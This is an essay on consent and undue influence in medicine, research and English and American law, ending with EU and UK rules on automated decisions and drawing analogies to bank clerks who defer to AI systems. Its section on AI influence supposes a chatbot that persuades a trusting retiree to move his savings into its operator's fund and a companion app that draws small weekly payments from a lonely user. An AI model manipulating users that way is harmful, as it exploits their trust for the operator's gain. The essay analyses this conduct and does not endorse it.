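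The harder problem is that if detention makes voluntary consent impossible, a detained patient could not consent to having his appendix out either. The court avoided this result by holding that detained patients can consent to accepted neurosurgery, and it called informed consent "a requirement of variable demands". The coercive setting therefore invalidated consent only in combination with an operation that was dangerous, irreversible and of doubtful benefit. The judges also relied on constitutional rights to privacy and to generate ideas, which would protect a patient's mind even if his consent were perfect.

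A rule that covers a whole setting also blocks people who sincerely want what it forbids. California was more permissive. Under the law at issue in the California Court of Appeal's *Aden v. Younger*, detained patients could refuse psychosurgery, or choose it if they gave written, witnessed consent, which they could withdraw at any time. Doe's signature would have partly met those conditions, which is a reason to doubt that they were enough.

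The comparison with *Kaimowitz* is useful even though a workplace is not a locked hospital. If a bank sets its clerk a target of sixty decisions an hour and questions her whenever she overrules the AI system, she is under pressure to approve its decisions even if nobody tells her to. Interviewing her about one approval would probably not reveal this pressure. The bank would learn more by checking how often clerks in her position overrule the system.

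### Offers that are hard to refuse

Doctors can have similar power over patients who live at home. Valenti and Giacco (2022), in *Persuasion or coercion?*, analysed 36 focus groups with 227 mental health professionals from nine countries. The participants discussed cases such as that of a man with schizophrenia who refuses medication. In one version, his clinician offers to support his application for money to buy a television if he engages with treatment. In another, the team will help him avoid eviction only if he takes his medication or attends a drop-in centre.

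The professionals regarded only some influence as coercive. Valenti and Giacco conclude that influence becomes coercive when staff use something the patient needs as leverage, present their proposal as a conditional offer, and drive the choice themselves. They also found that professionals were rarely aware of these tensions in their daily work. Their account makes both the television and the eviction look suspicious. But the team had previously helped the man keep his home, so with the eviction he stood to lose something he could reasonably expect, whereas the television would have been an extra.

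When researchers pay people to join trials, ethicists worry about undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it spoils the decision to accept it. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thinks this worry is mostly confused, because an ethics committee must check that a trial's risks are reasonable before it begins. If the committee does its job, money cannot lure people into taking unreasonable risks. If it approves an unreasonable trial, the committee is at fault, not the payment. Emanuel adds that people take jobs for money all the time, and hardly anyone thinks their employers have wronged them by paying.

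Evidence from real trials supports part of his case. Scott Halpern and colleagues ran randomized experiments on payment inside two trials that were actually recruiting patients. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, cite this work among the evidence that large incentives do not distort people's view of the risks. They also report that payment did not affect the willingness of richer and poorer patients significantly differently. In another study, across five trials, an offer of £100 increased the number of patients who consented by 5 percent, with the strongest effect among those on middle incomes. These results make it less likely that payments blind people to danger or work only on the poor. (Paid healthy volunteers are a different group, and studies suggest that they come mainly from poorer backgrounds.)

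Al and colleagues accept that payments seldom distort judgments of risk. A second worry is that money may tempt people to hide medical conditions that would exclude them. Some people do, but it is unclear whether smaller payments would prevent this, and researchers can often check eligibility in other ways. Al and colleagues object to undue inducement in a third sense, where the payment is irresistible. Suppose a woman distrusts a research institution and strongly wants to stay out of its trial, but joins because she cannot turn down the money. They argue that the money has controlled her even if the trial is perfectly safe.

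Al and colleagues are right that safety does not settle whether a choice was voluntary. Emanuel's reply about unreasonable risks does not apply to this case, and his comparison with jobs is weaker than it looks. Al and colleagues answer that trial participants let others use their bodies, which calls for a higher standard of voluntariness than office work does.

It is less clear that many payments are irresistible in this sense. Al and colleagues describe both a person who cannot resist an incentive and one who finds it hard to decline. Someone who needs rent money may find an offer hard to decline because accepting it is her best option, and withdrawing the offer would leave her with the same rent to pay. One difference between her and Doe is that the researchers did not make her poor, whereas the state that wanted to operate on Doe was also holding him.

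Al and colleagues suggest telling a reluctant choice from an involuntary one by asking whether the person would feel alienated from her decision if she reflected on how she came to make it. They propose measuring this indirectly, through regret and dropout rates. Dropout seems a poor measure, because a person paid at the start may leave because she already has the money, and one paid at the end may stay to get it. Regret is better, though people also regret free choices that turn out badly. In the absence of better data, the paper suggests limiting incentives to 100 euros, not counting travel costs or compensation for participants' time.

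### Agreeing in advance to be steered

Clinicians can also influence patients without offering them anything. A nudge is a way of presenting options that is meant to steer people towards one of them. A doctor might mention the treatment she prefers first, make it look like the middle course between two extremes, or describe it in a warmer tone. Some nudges bypass the patient's reasoning, and the patient may never notice them.

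Abernethy (2026), in *Choosing how to decide*, argues that a patient can make such influence acceptable by agreeing to it beforehand. His proposal covers decisions near the end of life, such as a choice between palliative care, assisted dying and a harsh treatment that might prolong life. It applies only when no option is medically superior, the patient has capacity, and the patient and clinician know and trust each other. The clinician first explains the condition and the options as neutrally as possible, then asks whether the patient wants only information or wants the clinician to take part in the decision in other ways.

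If the patient wants more than information, the clinician asks who should lead the discussion, whether she may challenge the patient's views and values, and whether the patient would like a recommendation. She must always aim to help the patient choose in line with the patient's own values, and may not steer the patient towards hers. The patient can change the arrangement at any time.

Some ethicists think doctors should never recommend an option in such personal decisions. Abernethy replies that people often want advice on personal matters, and that a patient who asks for her doctor's recommendation has shown that it is material to her. This seems right for recommendations, which the patient can hear, question and reject. Nudges are a harder case, because she cannot reject an influence she has not noticed.

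Abernethy holds that a patient's consent covers nudges only if the clinician discloses the kinds of technique she may use and the main advantages and drawbacks of each arrangement. The drawbacks include the patient's tendency to defer to authority and the clinician's unconscious biases. The clinician must also disclose conflicts of interest and relevant personal views, such as opposition to assisted dying, and say that she is not an expert on what the patient values. She does not have to announce each nudge, which Abernethy compares to surgery, where a patient consents to an operation without approving every incision.

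The comparison is weaker than it appears, because a nudge affects the judgment a patient would use to decide whether to stop the nudging, while a surgeon's incisions do not affect her ability to judge whether the operation was a good idea. Her right to change her mind therefore protects her less than it does in other kinds of treatment. A general warning may not help much either, since people in the coin-jar experiments who knew that their adviser had a conflict of interest still did not discount the advice enough.

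In defending recommendations, Abernethy draws a loose comparison with hypnosis, which a person can validly agree to undergo. Hypnosis is closer to a nudge than to a recommendation, since hypnosis and nudges can both bypass a person's reasoning. It also shows a limit of advance consent, because if a person agreed to be hypnotized and then signed away her house under hypnosis, her earlier agreement would not make the signature valid. A patient's consent to being influenced can mean that the clinician does not wrong her by influencing her. Whether she then authorizes a particular treatment is a separate question, which depends on how she reached that decision. Abernethy's rule that clinicians should mostly steer patients towards careful thinking, not towards a particular option, is more relevant to that question than her advance consent is.

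Abernethy considers three ways the first consent can itself be steered. The patient may defer to authority, lack important information, or fear worse care if she displeases the clinician. He answers that the clinician must present the arrangements neutrally, make the disclosures, and promise that no choice will bring punishment or reward. He adds that a patient who agrees to surgery largely out of deference has still validly agreed, and that the same should hold for the first consent.

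These safeguards probably reduce the problem, but the clinician has to apply them. Abernethy concedes that doctors can steer patients unconsciously, even when trying only to inform them. If so, a doctor who enjoys giving advice may make the advisory arrangement sound more attractive without meaning to. Asking the patient to consent to this influence would raise the same problem, because the doctor could unintentionally influence that consent too. It would be better for someone else to offer the first choice, and for the patient to explain her final decision to a person who had not tried to influence it. Abernethy says the proposal needs testing with patients.

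An approver could likewise ask an AI system to rank her options or argue for one of them. If the decision is about her own affairs, she may reasonably accept some steering in return for help, but a clerk deciding an application cannot accept it on the applicant's behalf.

### Having someone else ask

Research ethics already has a rule for patients who depend on the person seeking their consent. A patient whose own doctor invites her to join his trial may fear disappointing him or receiving worse care. The 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, requires a qualified person who is "completely independent of this relationship" to seek consent in such cases.

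*Strengths and weaknesses of guideline approaches to safeguard voluntary informed consent* (Dekking, van der Graaf and van Delden, 2014) compares eight sets of guidelines on this problem. Some, like the Declaration, change who asks for consent or who explains the study. Others change what the patient hears, for example by requiring doctors to tell her that refusing will not affect her care. Dekking and colleagues think both kinds of safeguard are necessary, but only two of the eight sets include both.

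Each approach has weaknesses. The independent person is often a research nurse, who may not be independent. The doctor will usually find out what the patient decided, whoever asked her. A patient may not dare to use her right to withdraw while she still needs the doctor's care. Dekking and colleagues therefore recommend that a nurse obtain the consent, that the patient be able to bring in a counsellor concerned only with her interests, and that doctors and nurses both disclose their research interests. They do not think dependence always amounts to undue influence, and they accept that the doctor may be the best person to explain a very specialized study.

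An independent person might have helped T by asking her about a transfusion while her mother was out of the room and telling her that she could die without one. The man in *U* would have needed someone from outside the clinic, because the pressure came from its staff. A committee did review Doe's consent, although Rodin had set it up. One member asked Doe sensible questions and got reassuring answers, but this did not change his confinement to the ward.

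The same limit applies to an approver. A bank can let a clerk take her doubts about an AI system to someone outside the team that runs it, but this will do little good if her manager still sees every refusal and counts it against her.

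## Undue influence in gifts and contracts: Allcard and Etridge

Two of the judges in *Re T* would not apply the law on gifts and contracts to a blood transfusion. Under that law, a court can sometimes infer that one person abused his influence over another, even though nobody else knows what passed between them, and set the transaction aside for undue influence. Most of the cases are about money and houses, but they deal more directly than medical law does with people who understand what they are signing and sign because of someone else's influence.

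### The novice and the Mother Superior

In 1868 a London priest introduced Miss Allcard, aged 26, to the Sisters of the Poor, a charitable Anglican sisterhood. Her wealthy father died the same year and left her property. She joined the sisterhood in 1870, and from 1871 she gave large sums of money and railway stock to Miss Skinner, its Mother Superior. According to Allen's *Allcard v Skinner* (2022), she had by then accepted a vow of poverty and a rule of obedience. She could not take outside advice without Miss Skinner's consent, and when she spoke of leaving, Miss Skinner told her she was bound for life. She left anyway in 1879, became a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 sued to recover gifts worth £10,171, well over a million pounds in 2020 money.

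Mr Justice Kekewich ruled against Miss Allcard. According to The Spectator in February 1887, the evidence showed that she was unusually intelligent, had taken good advice and knew exactly what she had done. Kekewich gave particular weight to her state of mind when she first learned of the sisterhood's vows, and to the advice of her brother, a barrister. Her understanding and the advice she received would largely meet the standards of a consent form.

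The Court of Appeal considered only two gifts of railway stock from 1874, and took a different view of them. It held that the law presumes influence in such a relationship, so Miss Skinner had to show that the gifts were free of it. She could not, largely because Miss Allcard had received too little independent advice. Lord Justice Lindley pointed out that the vow of poverty required Miss Allcard to give up her property, but not to give it to the sisterhood. She could have given it to the poor, but must have felt that Miss Skinner expected some of it.

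The judges did not find that Miss Skinner had behaved badly. She had put no pressure on Miss Allcard and had not spent the money on herself. Lord Justice Cotton said courts step in to stop people abusing such relationships, whether or not the recipient has done anything wrong. Lord Justice Bowen described the rule as "a fetter placed upon the conscience of the recipient", not a limit on what the giver may do.

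Bowen also thought Kekewich had looked at the wrong moment. Miss Allcard had chosen the religious life freely, but the court had to examine her condition when she made each gift. The same applies to an approver who tested an AI system carefully before adopting it. After a year of accepting its proposals, she may judge them less independently than she did in the first week.

Miss Allcard still lost, because she had waited six years after leaving to ask for her money. She argued that she had not known her rights. In a passage reproduced in an open textbook from the CAUL OER Collective, the court answered that any ignorance was the result of "her own resolution". (The Spectator reported that her first Catholic director had dissuaded her from reclaiming the money, so those six years may not have been as free of religious influence as the court assumed.)

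MacKenzie and Nair (2020), in *Undue Influence and Mortgages*, suggest that Victorian suspicion of religious orders may have affected the decision in *Allcard*, since a nun would normally keep a vow of poverty by making such gifts. Allen complains that the decision gives later courts little help in deciding when religious influence becomes undue. He describes an Australian case, *Hartigan*, in which a woman gave her family home to the founders of a Hare Krishna community after reading scriptures about giving. The judge found undue influence even though the founders had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching. The result seems less harsh given that the community could have refused the house.

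### Two facts that shift the burden

*Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (Bingham, Nicholls and colleagues, 2001), the leading modern case, is about wives who put up the family home as security for their husbands' debts. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, decided eight such appeals together. In seven, a bank wanted possession of the home, and the wife replied that her husband had obtained her signature by undue influence. In the eighth, a wife was suing the solicitor who had advised her.

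Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the judges supported, began by asking, as a court had in an 1807 case, how the person came to intend the transaction. If someone produced the intention by unacceptable means, the transaction cannot stand. Unacceptable means include threats and other open pressure, as well as taking unfair advantage of a relationship in which one person has come to depend on another. The second kind can happen without any visible persuasion. For example, a woman who leaves all money matters to her husband may sign whatever he puts in front of her.

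Lawyers call open pressure "actual" undue influence and abuse of a relationship "presumed" undue influence. Lord Clyde, another of the judges, disliked these labels because they confuse what undue influence is with how someone proves it. The influence was actual in every successful claim, however it was proved.

The person who complains of undue influence has to prove it. But she will normally have done enough, unless the other side has a good answer, if she proves two facts:

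1. She placed trust and confidence in the other person to manage her financial affairs, or he had gained some similar ascendancy over her.
2. The transaction calls for explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily account for it.

The court may then infer that he abused his influence unless he produces evidence to the contrary, for example that she had received frank, independent advice or had planned the gift long before she met him. The judge weighs all of this at the end of the trial, so the "presumption of undue influence" is only a way of reasoning from circumstantial evidence. In *Bainbrigge v Browne*, a Victorian case that Lord Nicholls used as an illustration, an impoverished father got his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance for his mortgage debts. Nobody could prove that he had pressed them, but he did not come to court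 to explain himself, and the children won.

In some relationships, the law presumes that one person has influence over the other. A client does not have to prove that she trusted her solicitor, nor a patient that she trusted her doctor, and the solicitor or doctor cannot argue otherwise. The same rule covers parents and their children, guardians and wards, and trustees and beneficiaries. It establishes only that there was influence, not that anyone abused it. The rule does not cover husbands and wives, because there is nothing unusual about a wife giving her husband substantial financial help.

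The banks' opponents asked the House of Lords to drop the requirement that the transaction call for explanation. Lord Nicholls refused because, without it, courts would presume undue influence whenever a child gave a parent a Christmas present or a client agreed to pay her solicitor's reasonable fees. A transaction that is worse for the vulnerable person needs a better explanation.

In Etridge, Lord Nicholls did not think that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts ordinarily calls for explanation. She gets nothing from the bank in return, but if the business supports the family, she has her own reasons to keep it going. A husband may also be somewhat too optimistic about his prospects without exerting undue influence. But he abuses his position if he misdescribes the transaction, or if he decides for both of them and puts his own interests first.

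This method is useful when nobody can observe the influence itself. A bank worried about a clerk's heavy reliance on an AI system could look for approvals that ordinary reasons do not explain, such as a large loan to an applicant with no income, and ask her to account for them. However, the method would miss mistakes that do not call for explanation, such as a wrongful refusal that looks like every other refusal.

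### Why the bank has to act

English law does not usually require one party to a contract to check whether someone else improperly influenced the other. The House of Lords made an exception in *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, which Simler (2025) summarizes in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc*. Mr O'Brien wanted to secure an overdraft for a company in which his wife had no interest. He told her that the mortgage on their home was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks. Neither was true, but she signed the mortgage without reading it, and the overdraft grew to more than £154,000. The court let the bank enforce the mortgage against her only up to £60,000.

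Under *O'Brien*, certain facts put a bank "on inquiry", and it must then take reasonable steps or risk losing its security. Lord Nicholls admitted that the phrase is misleading, because the bank does not have to inquire into anything. Its steps are meant to reduce the risk that a wife signs because of a misapprehension or undue influence, not to discover whether her husband has wronged her. He thought that real inquiries would be expensive and inconclusive, and that the questions would outrage many wives.

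Lord Nicholls set the threshold low. A bank is put on inquiry whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, however independent she is. The same holds for husbands, unmarried couples, and anyone else whose relationship with the debtor is not commercial. In one earlier case, a junior employee who owned no shares in her employer's company had given an unlimited guarantee of its overdraft and a charge over her flat. A bank cannot sensibly measure how much a particular daughter trusts her father, so the rule depends only on facts the bank already has.

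Lord Nicholls was also trying to protect people's ability to borrow against their homes. More than two-thirds of British householders owned their homes, and many small businesses started with money raised on the owner's house. If banks could not rely on a wife's signature, they would stop lending on jointly owned homes, including to couples who both wanted the loan.

### What the solicitor must explain

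Banks did not want to meet with wives, because customers tended to claim later that a manager had promised them something. *Etridge* lets a bank rely on a solicitor instead, under what is now called the *Etridge* protocol. The bank writes directly to the wife, tells her that it wants a solicitor's confirmation so that she cannot later dispute the documents, and asks her to choose the solicitor. It sends the solicitor the relevant financial information, with the husband's permission. If the bank suspects that the husband has misled her, it must tell the solicitor why. It may not go ahead until she has replied and the solicitor has confirmed in writing that he has explained the documents and their practical implications to her.

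The solicitor must see the wife face to face, without her husband, and avoid technical language. Lord Nicholls listed a "core minimum" for the conversation. The solicitor explains the documents and what they could lead to, including the loss of her home and bankruptcy. He discusses how serious the risks are, including the amount of the loan, the bank's power to increase it without asking her, and whether the couple could repay it by other means. He tells her clearly that she has a choice. Finally, he checks whether she wants to proceed or would prefer him to negotiate, for example for a lower limit on her liability.

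This is more demanding than most disclosure rules in medicine, since it covers the state of the husband's debts as well as the document. It also responds to poor legal advice. The wives' lawyers had argued that independent legal advice was "a fiction" and the whole system "a charade", because solicitors often did little more than witness a signature. Lord Nicholls called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals. The *O'Brien* rules had been in force for only eight years, so a safeguard can quickly become a formality.

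The protocol has weak points. A wife's solicitor may also be her husband's. Lord Nicholls acknowledged that she might feel inhibited with such a solicitor, and that he might unconsciously put her interests second, but he thought the expense of a separate one outweighed this. And if the solicitor does his job badly, the bank may usually still enforce the guarantee, leaving the wife to sue him. The bank loses this protection if it knows, or ought to realize, that she did not get proper advice, or if the solicitor was never acting for her. Mrs Wallace, one of the eight, won her appeal on that last point. (Mrs Etridge lost hers.)

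### Understanding without freedom

Even excellent advice may not remove the influence. A person can fully understand the consequences of a large gift and still make it under someone else's control. Lord Nicholls therefore treated outside advice as one piece of evidence, and a court has to decide from all the facts whether the advice had an "emancipating effect".

The Court of Appeal in *Etridge* had required a solicitor to satisfy himself that his client was free from improper influence, and to stop acting for her if he was not satisfied and she insisted on going ahead. The House of Lords thought this went much too far. Lord Nicholls quoted an older judge's remark that independent advice does not mean independent approval. A competent adult may make a financially unwise decision for her own reasons, and a solicitor should withdraw only when it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously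 wronging her.

Lord Bingham acknowledged that the protocol should virtually eliminate the risk that a husband has misled his wife about the facts, but only reduce the risk that he has coerced her, to a level at which the bank may properly lend. A wife whose husband will make her life miserable if she refuses can understand every risk explained at the meeting and still sign. Telling her that the decision is hers may help if she had assumed it was not, but it does not protect her from how her husband will treat her if she refuses.

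One can defend the compromise by arguing that most wives who sign are not victims and that the wife is risking her own property. The second argument does not apply to a clerk who approves credit refusals, because she is not risking her own property. Training her in an AI system's faults does not remove the pressure on her if her manager dislikes exceptions, just as a solicitor's advice may not free a wife from her husband's influence.

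The cases also suggest what would make a second opinion independent. Lord Nicholls quoted an earlier judge who wanted advice "removed entirely from the suspected atmosphere". A second AI system from the same supplier, working from the first system's summary, would hardly meet that description.

### A line at anything more than trivial

*Etridge* did not settle how to treat loans that are partly joint and partly for one person's benefit. Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she began a relationship with Nicholas Bishop, a builder, in late 2011. She owned a mortgage-free home worth about £600,000 and had £150,000 in savings. He persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was still building, which already carried a debt. In 2013 the couple remortgaged it for £384,000, and the same solicitor acted for both of them and the bank.

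The bank believed that most of the money would pay off the existing mortgage and buy another property. It also knew that £39,500 would clear Bishop's car loan and credit card, but not that £142,000 would go to his former wife. After the relationship ended, the couple fell into arrears and the bank sought possession of the house.

The trial judge found that Bishop had exerted undue influence, but held that the bank was not on inquiry because only about a tenth of the loan was for his own debts. Two higher courts agreed. The Court of Appeal applied a test that looked at the loan as a whole and asked, as a matter of fact and degree, whether it was for his purposes or theirs.

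All five justices disagreed in the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025). A bank is now on inquiry if more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan visibly goes to pay one borrower's debts. Using part of the loan for joint purposes does not make the rest any safer. Since £39,500 was not trivial, the bank should have followed the protocol.

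In the Court of Appeal, Sir Geoffrey Vos had objected that a bank cannot know who benefited from a car or a credit card. Lady Simler answered that the bank only has to see whether one borrower is taking on liability for a debt that was not hers, for no personal gain. Vos also predicted arguments over what counts as trivial, and 3VB (2025), a set of barristers' chambers, agrees that some uncertainty remains. But a dispute about whether a sum is trivial is much narrower than one about the purpose of a whole loan. 3VB adds that banks will need the protocol more often.

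The same choice arises for AI agents. A company could require extra explanation whenever a supervisor thinks an approver is too trusting, or whenever an agent's command would delete customer records. The second rule is easier to apply and harder to evade. But it will also interrupt people who don't need the explanation, and they may start to treat it as a formality, as the wives' solicitors treated their advice.

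### Two American lists of signs

American courts have tried to describe undue pressure. On 10 June 1964, police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a California elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime. After his release on bail, the district superintendent and the school principal came to his home. According to Quimbee's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, they threatened to suspend him and publicize his dismissal proceedings unless he resigned immediately. He said that he had not slept for about forty hours, and that they told him they had his interests at heart and there was no time to consult a lawyer. He resigned the next day. When the criminal case against him collapsed, he asked for his job back.

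Fleming (1966), in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, held that he had no case for duress or fraud, since the district was entitled to start dismissal proceedings, but that he could sue for undue influence. The law report describes this as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment", in words OutHistory reproduces. Justice Fleming listed seven signs of it:

- discussing the transaction at an unusual or inappropriate time
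- completing it in an unusual place
- insisting on finishing at once
- stressing the terrible consequences of delay
- using several persuaders against one person
- the absence of any adviser on the weaker side
- claiming that there is no time to consult one

No single sign is enough, but several together may show that the persuasion was excessive.

California later wrote a broader test into section 15610.70 of its Welfare and Institutions Code. The section defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and leads to an inequitable result, and it requires courts to consider four factors.

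| What the statute tells courts to consider | Some of its examples | Closest signs in *Odorizzi* |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's vulnerability | Illness, age, isolation, distress, dependency, and whether the influencer knew | None in the list, though Odorizzi's exhaustion mattered |
| The influencer's apparent authority | Family member, carer, lawyer, spiritual adviser, expert | None |
| The influencer's actions or tactics | Controlling sleep, information or contact with others; affection or intimidation; haste and secrecy | Most of the seven |
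| The fairness of the result | The cost to the victim, a break with earlier plans, what she got in return | None |

Under the statute, an unfair result alone does not prove undue influence. Similarly, English courts question a strange transaction only when there is also a relationship of influence between the parties.

The *Odorizzi* list describes sudden pressure and fits slow influence badly. Miss Allcard made her gifts over several years, and nobody hurried her. The statute would cover the rule against outside advice, Miss Skinner's spiritual authority and the size of the gifts.

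Both lists may help identify undue influence in AI-shaped decisions. A prompt that requires an answer at the end of a shift and emphasizes the consequences of delay shares some features with the visitors' conduct in Odorizzi, and five AI agents that endorse one another's plan are several persuaders against one person. But an AI system that prepares a decision nearly always controls some of the approver's information, so that item on the statute's list would apply to almost every approval. It would be stronger evidence of undue influence if the system also made it difficult for the approver to get information elsewhere.

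A test of undue influence should probably treat vulnerability as evidence, not as a requirement. Looking for vulnerability draws attention to the victim's defects when the complaint is about the influencer's conduct, and intelligent people may not sue if they first have to call themselves weak. Vulnerability is still relevant because the same tactic can be harmless to one person and overwhelming to another. Two officials at the door, for example, are less of a threat to a rested man with a lawyer. Justice Fleming left room for this approach, because he recognized that extraordinary pressure can overcome a person of normal strength.

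### Wills

In England, someone who challenges a will generally cannot rely on a presumption of undue influence. She has to prove it directly, and for wills it means something close to coercion, which Allen notes is hard to prove. The usual justification is that the people with most influence over a dying man are often those he wants to provide for, so a presumption could force his widow to defend an ordinary will. But the challenger may have little evidence, because the best witness is dead and any pressure may have occurred in a house that nobody else visited.

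In May 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a middle course as part of a general overhaul of the law on wills. A court could infer undue influence when the evidence gave it reasonable grounds for suspicion, and anyone seeking to uphold the will would then have to rebut the inference. A relationship of influence and a beneficiary's part in getting the will made could both contribute to the suspicion. The proposal would make it easier to challenge a will when a carer had kept the family away and arranged the lawyer, without casting doubt on every bequest to a carer.

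Carla Spivack, an American law professor, would instead abolish the doctrine of undue influence for wills. She argues that courts use it to enforce conventional ideas about who deserves to inherit. A man's will is more likely to be challenged if he leaves everything to a new partner than if he leaves it to his children. Courts could still set a will aside for fraud, duress or incapacity.

Her objection also applies beyond wills, because Lindley's test in *Allcard* compared a gift with the "ordinary motives on which ordinary men act". That standard makes an unusual life suspicious in itself. But the remaining grounds would miss someone who is capable, undeceived and unthreatened, yet so dependent on a carer that they no longer form their own wishes. It seems better to judge a person's will against what they wanted before the influence began, as California's statute allows, than against what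 most people want.

### Influence by an AI system

Some legal scholars want to extend undue influence to digital manipulation. No court appears to have applied the doctrine to an AI system's persuasion yet, so one has to infer from the older cases how courts might apply it.

Suppose a retired man relies on a chatbot to manage his savings for a year, and the chatbot then persuades him to move nearly all the money into a fund owned by the company that runs it. He has placed trust and confidence in the company's product, and Lord Nicholls refused to limit the doctrine to a list of relationships. The transfer also calls for explanation. A court could therefore require the company to show that the man had decided freely, perhaps after seeing an independent adviser. This would help him greatly, because he could not explain how the chatbot had changed his mind, while the company would have records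 of the conversations and could test the system.

The company might reply that nobody meant to take advantage of him. *Etridge* supports this reply somewhat, because Lord Nicholls said that undue influence means the misuse of influence. *Allcard* supports it much less. Miss Skinner had not set out to exploit anyone, but the Court of Appeal still thought she could not keep gifts made under such influence without showing that the giver had been independent. That reasoning suits AI systems better because it depends on who benefits, not on what the influencer was thinking.

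The case would be harder if the fund belonged to an unconnected company that knew nothing about the chatbot, because the company, like the banks, would have dealt with him in good faith. A court might extend the idea behind *O'Brien* to sellers who pay for a chatbot's recommendations, because they know the adviser has a reason to favour them, but this would go well beyond guarantees.

A larger difficulty is that much digital manipulation works through small transactions. If a companion app persuades a lonely user to spend £10 a week, no single payment calls for explanation any more than a birthday present does. A court could look at the year's total, as it might with a series of gifts, but few people would sue for £520. Regulation in advance is more promising here, and the EU's AI Act already bans some manipulative systems.

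The doctrine would also be little help to people affected by somebody else's approval. If an AI system unduly influences a bank clerk to reject an application, the applicant suffers, but the clerk has made no gift or contract that a court could set aside. The applicant would need his own right to challenge the decision and a way to find out whether the clerk had really made it.

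## Human sign-off on automated decisions: SCHUFA and the UK rules

An applicant refused credit on an AI system's advice may have a right to challenge the refusal under data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Because of the word "solely", a company can escape the rule by involving a human. Courts and regulators have had to work out how much that human must do.

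### A right that works as a ban

Article 22 has three exceptions. A company may leave a significant decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

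The consent exception relies on ordinary informed consent, since the applicant is giving up one of his own protections. But he may agree only because he needs the loan.

### The score and the loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy people are. Its scores estimate how likely a consumer is to do something, such as repay a loan. To calculate a score, SCHUFA groups the consumer with people who have similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as they did.

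A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

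In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the score plays a "determining role" in whether a lender grants a loan. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, which was clearly automated. The effect on OQ depended on what lenders did with the score, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low. The CJEU held that this was enough to meet the third condition. It also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

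The judges wanted to close a gap in the law. If they had counted only the bank's action as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have done so because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. Companies could then have avoided Article 22 by having one firm produce the automated score and another employ the person who acted on it.

### What the score's weight does not reveal

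In SCHUFA, the court considered how much the score affects the outcome, even when someone else formally makes the decision. The same question is useful for assessing AI-shaped decisions. A bank clerk may have full authority to lend to someone with a low score, but if clerks at her bank almost never do so, her authority makes little difference.

However, a score's weight does not show whether anyone checked it. Suppose two clerks each receive a hundred applications with low scores and refuse ninety-eight. One reads every file and finds two errors, while the other reads nothing and approves two applicants because she recognizes their names. The score had the same weight in both cases, but only the first clerk's sign-off was genuine. A clerk who overruled the score half the time would reduce its weight, but she might be doing so at random.

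The CJEU did not have to tell such clerks apart, because it was deciding whether Article 22 covered the scoring company. It also left open how heavily a lender must rely on a score before it counts as determining. Reliance in "almost all cases" is enough, but reliance in two-thirds of cases might not be. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had determined the refusal, whether an exception to Article 22 applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for lawful automated decisions. The exception was doubtful because the German statute regulated how businesses use scores, not how agencies produce them.

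The wording of Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026 a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

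The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises several amendments to the GDPR, none of them to Article 22. But the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, and the final text depends on negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*). The existing Article 22 remains in force until they agree.

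### Meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of traits such as a person's reliability or health. The weight given to a score therefore still matters in the UK, but as one factor in that assessment.

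The new articles also relax the old prohibition. Organizations may now make most kinds of significant decision without a human, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved. Suppose a clerk clicks "approve" on the machine's decision without reading the case, and the bank wrongly counts this as meaningful involvement. The applicant is then worse off than if the bank had openly automated the decision, because no human has reviewed his case and the bank will deny him the right to have one do so.

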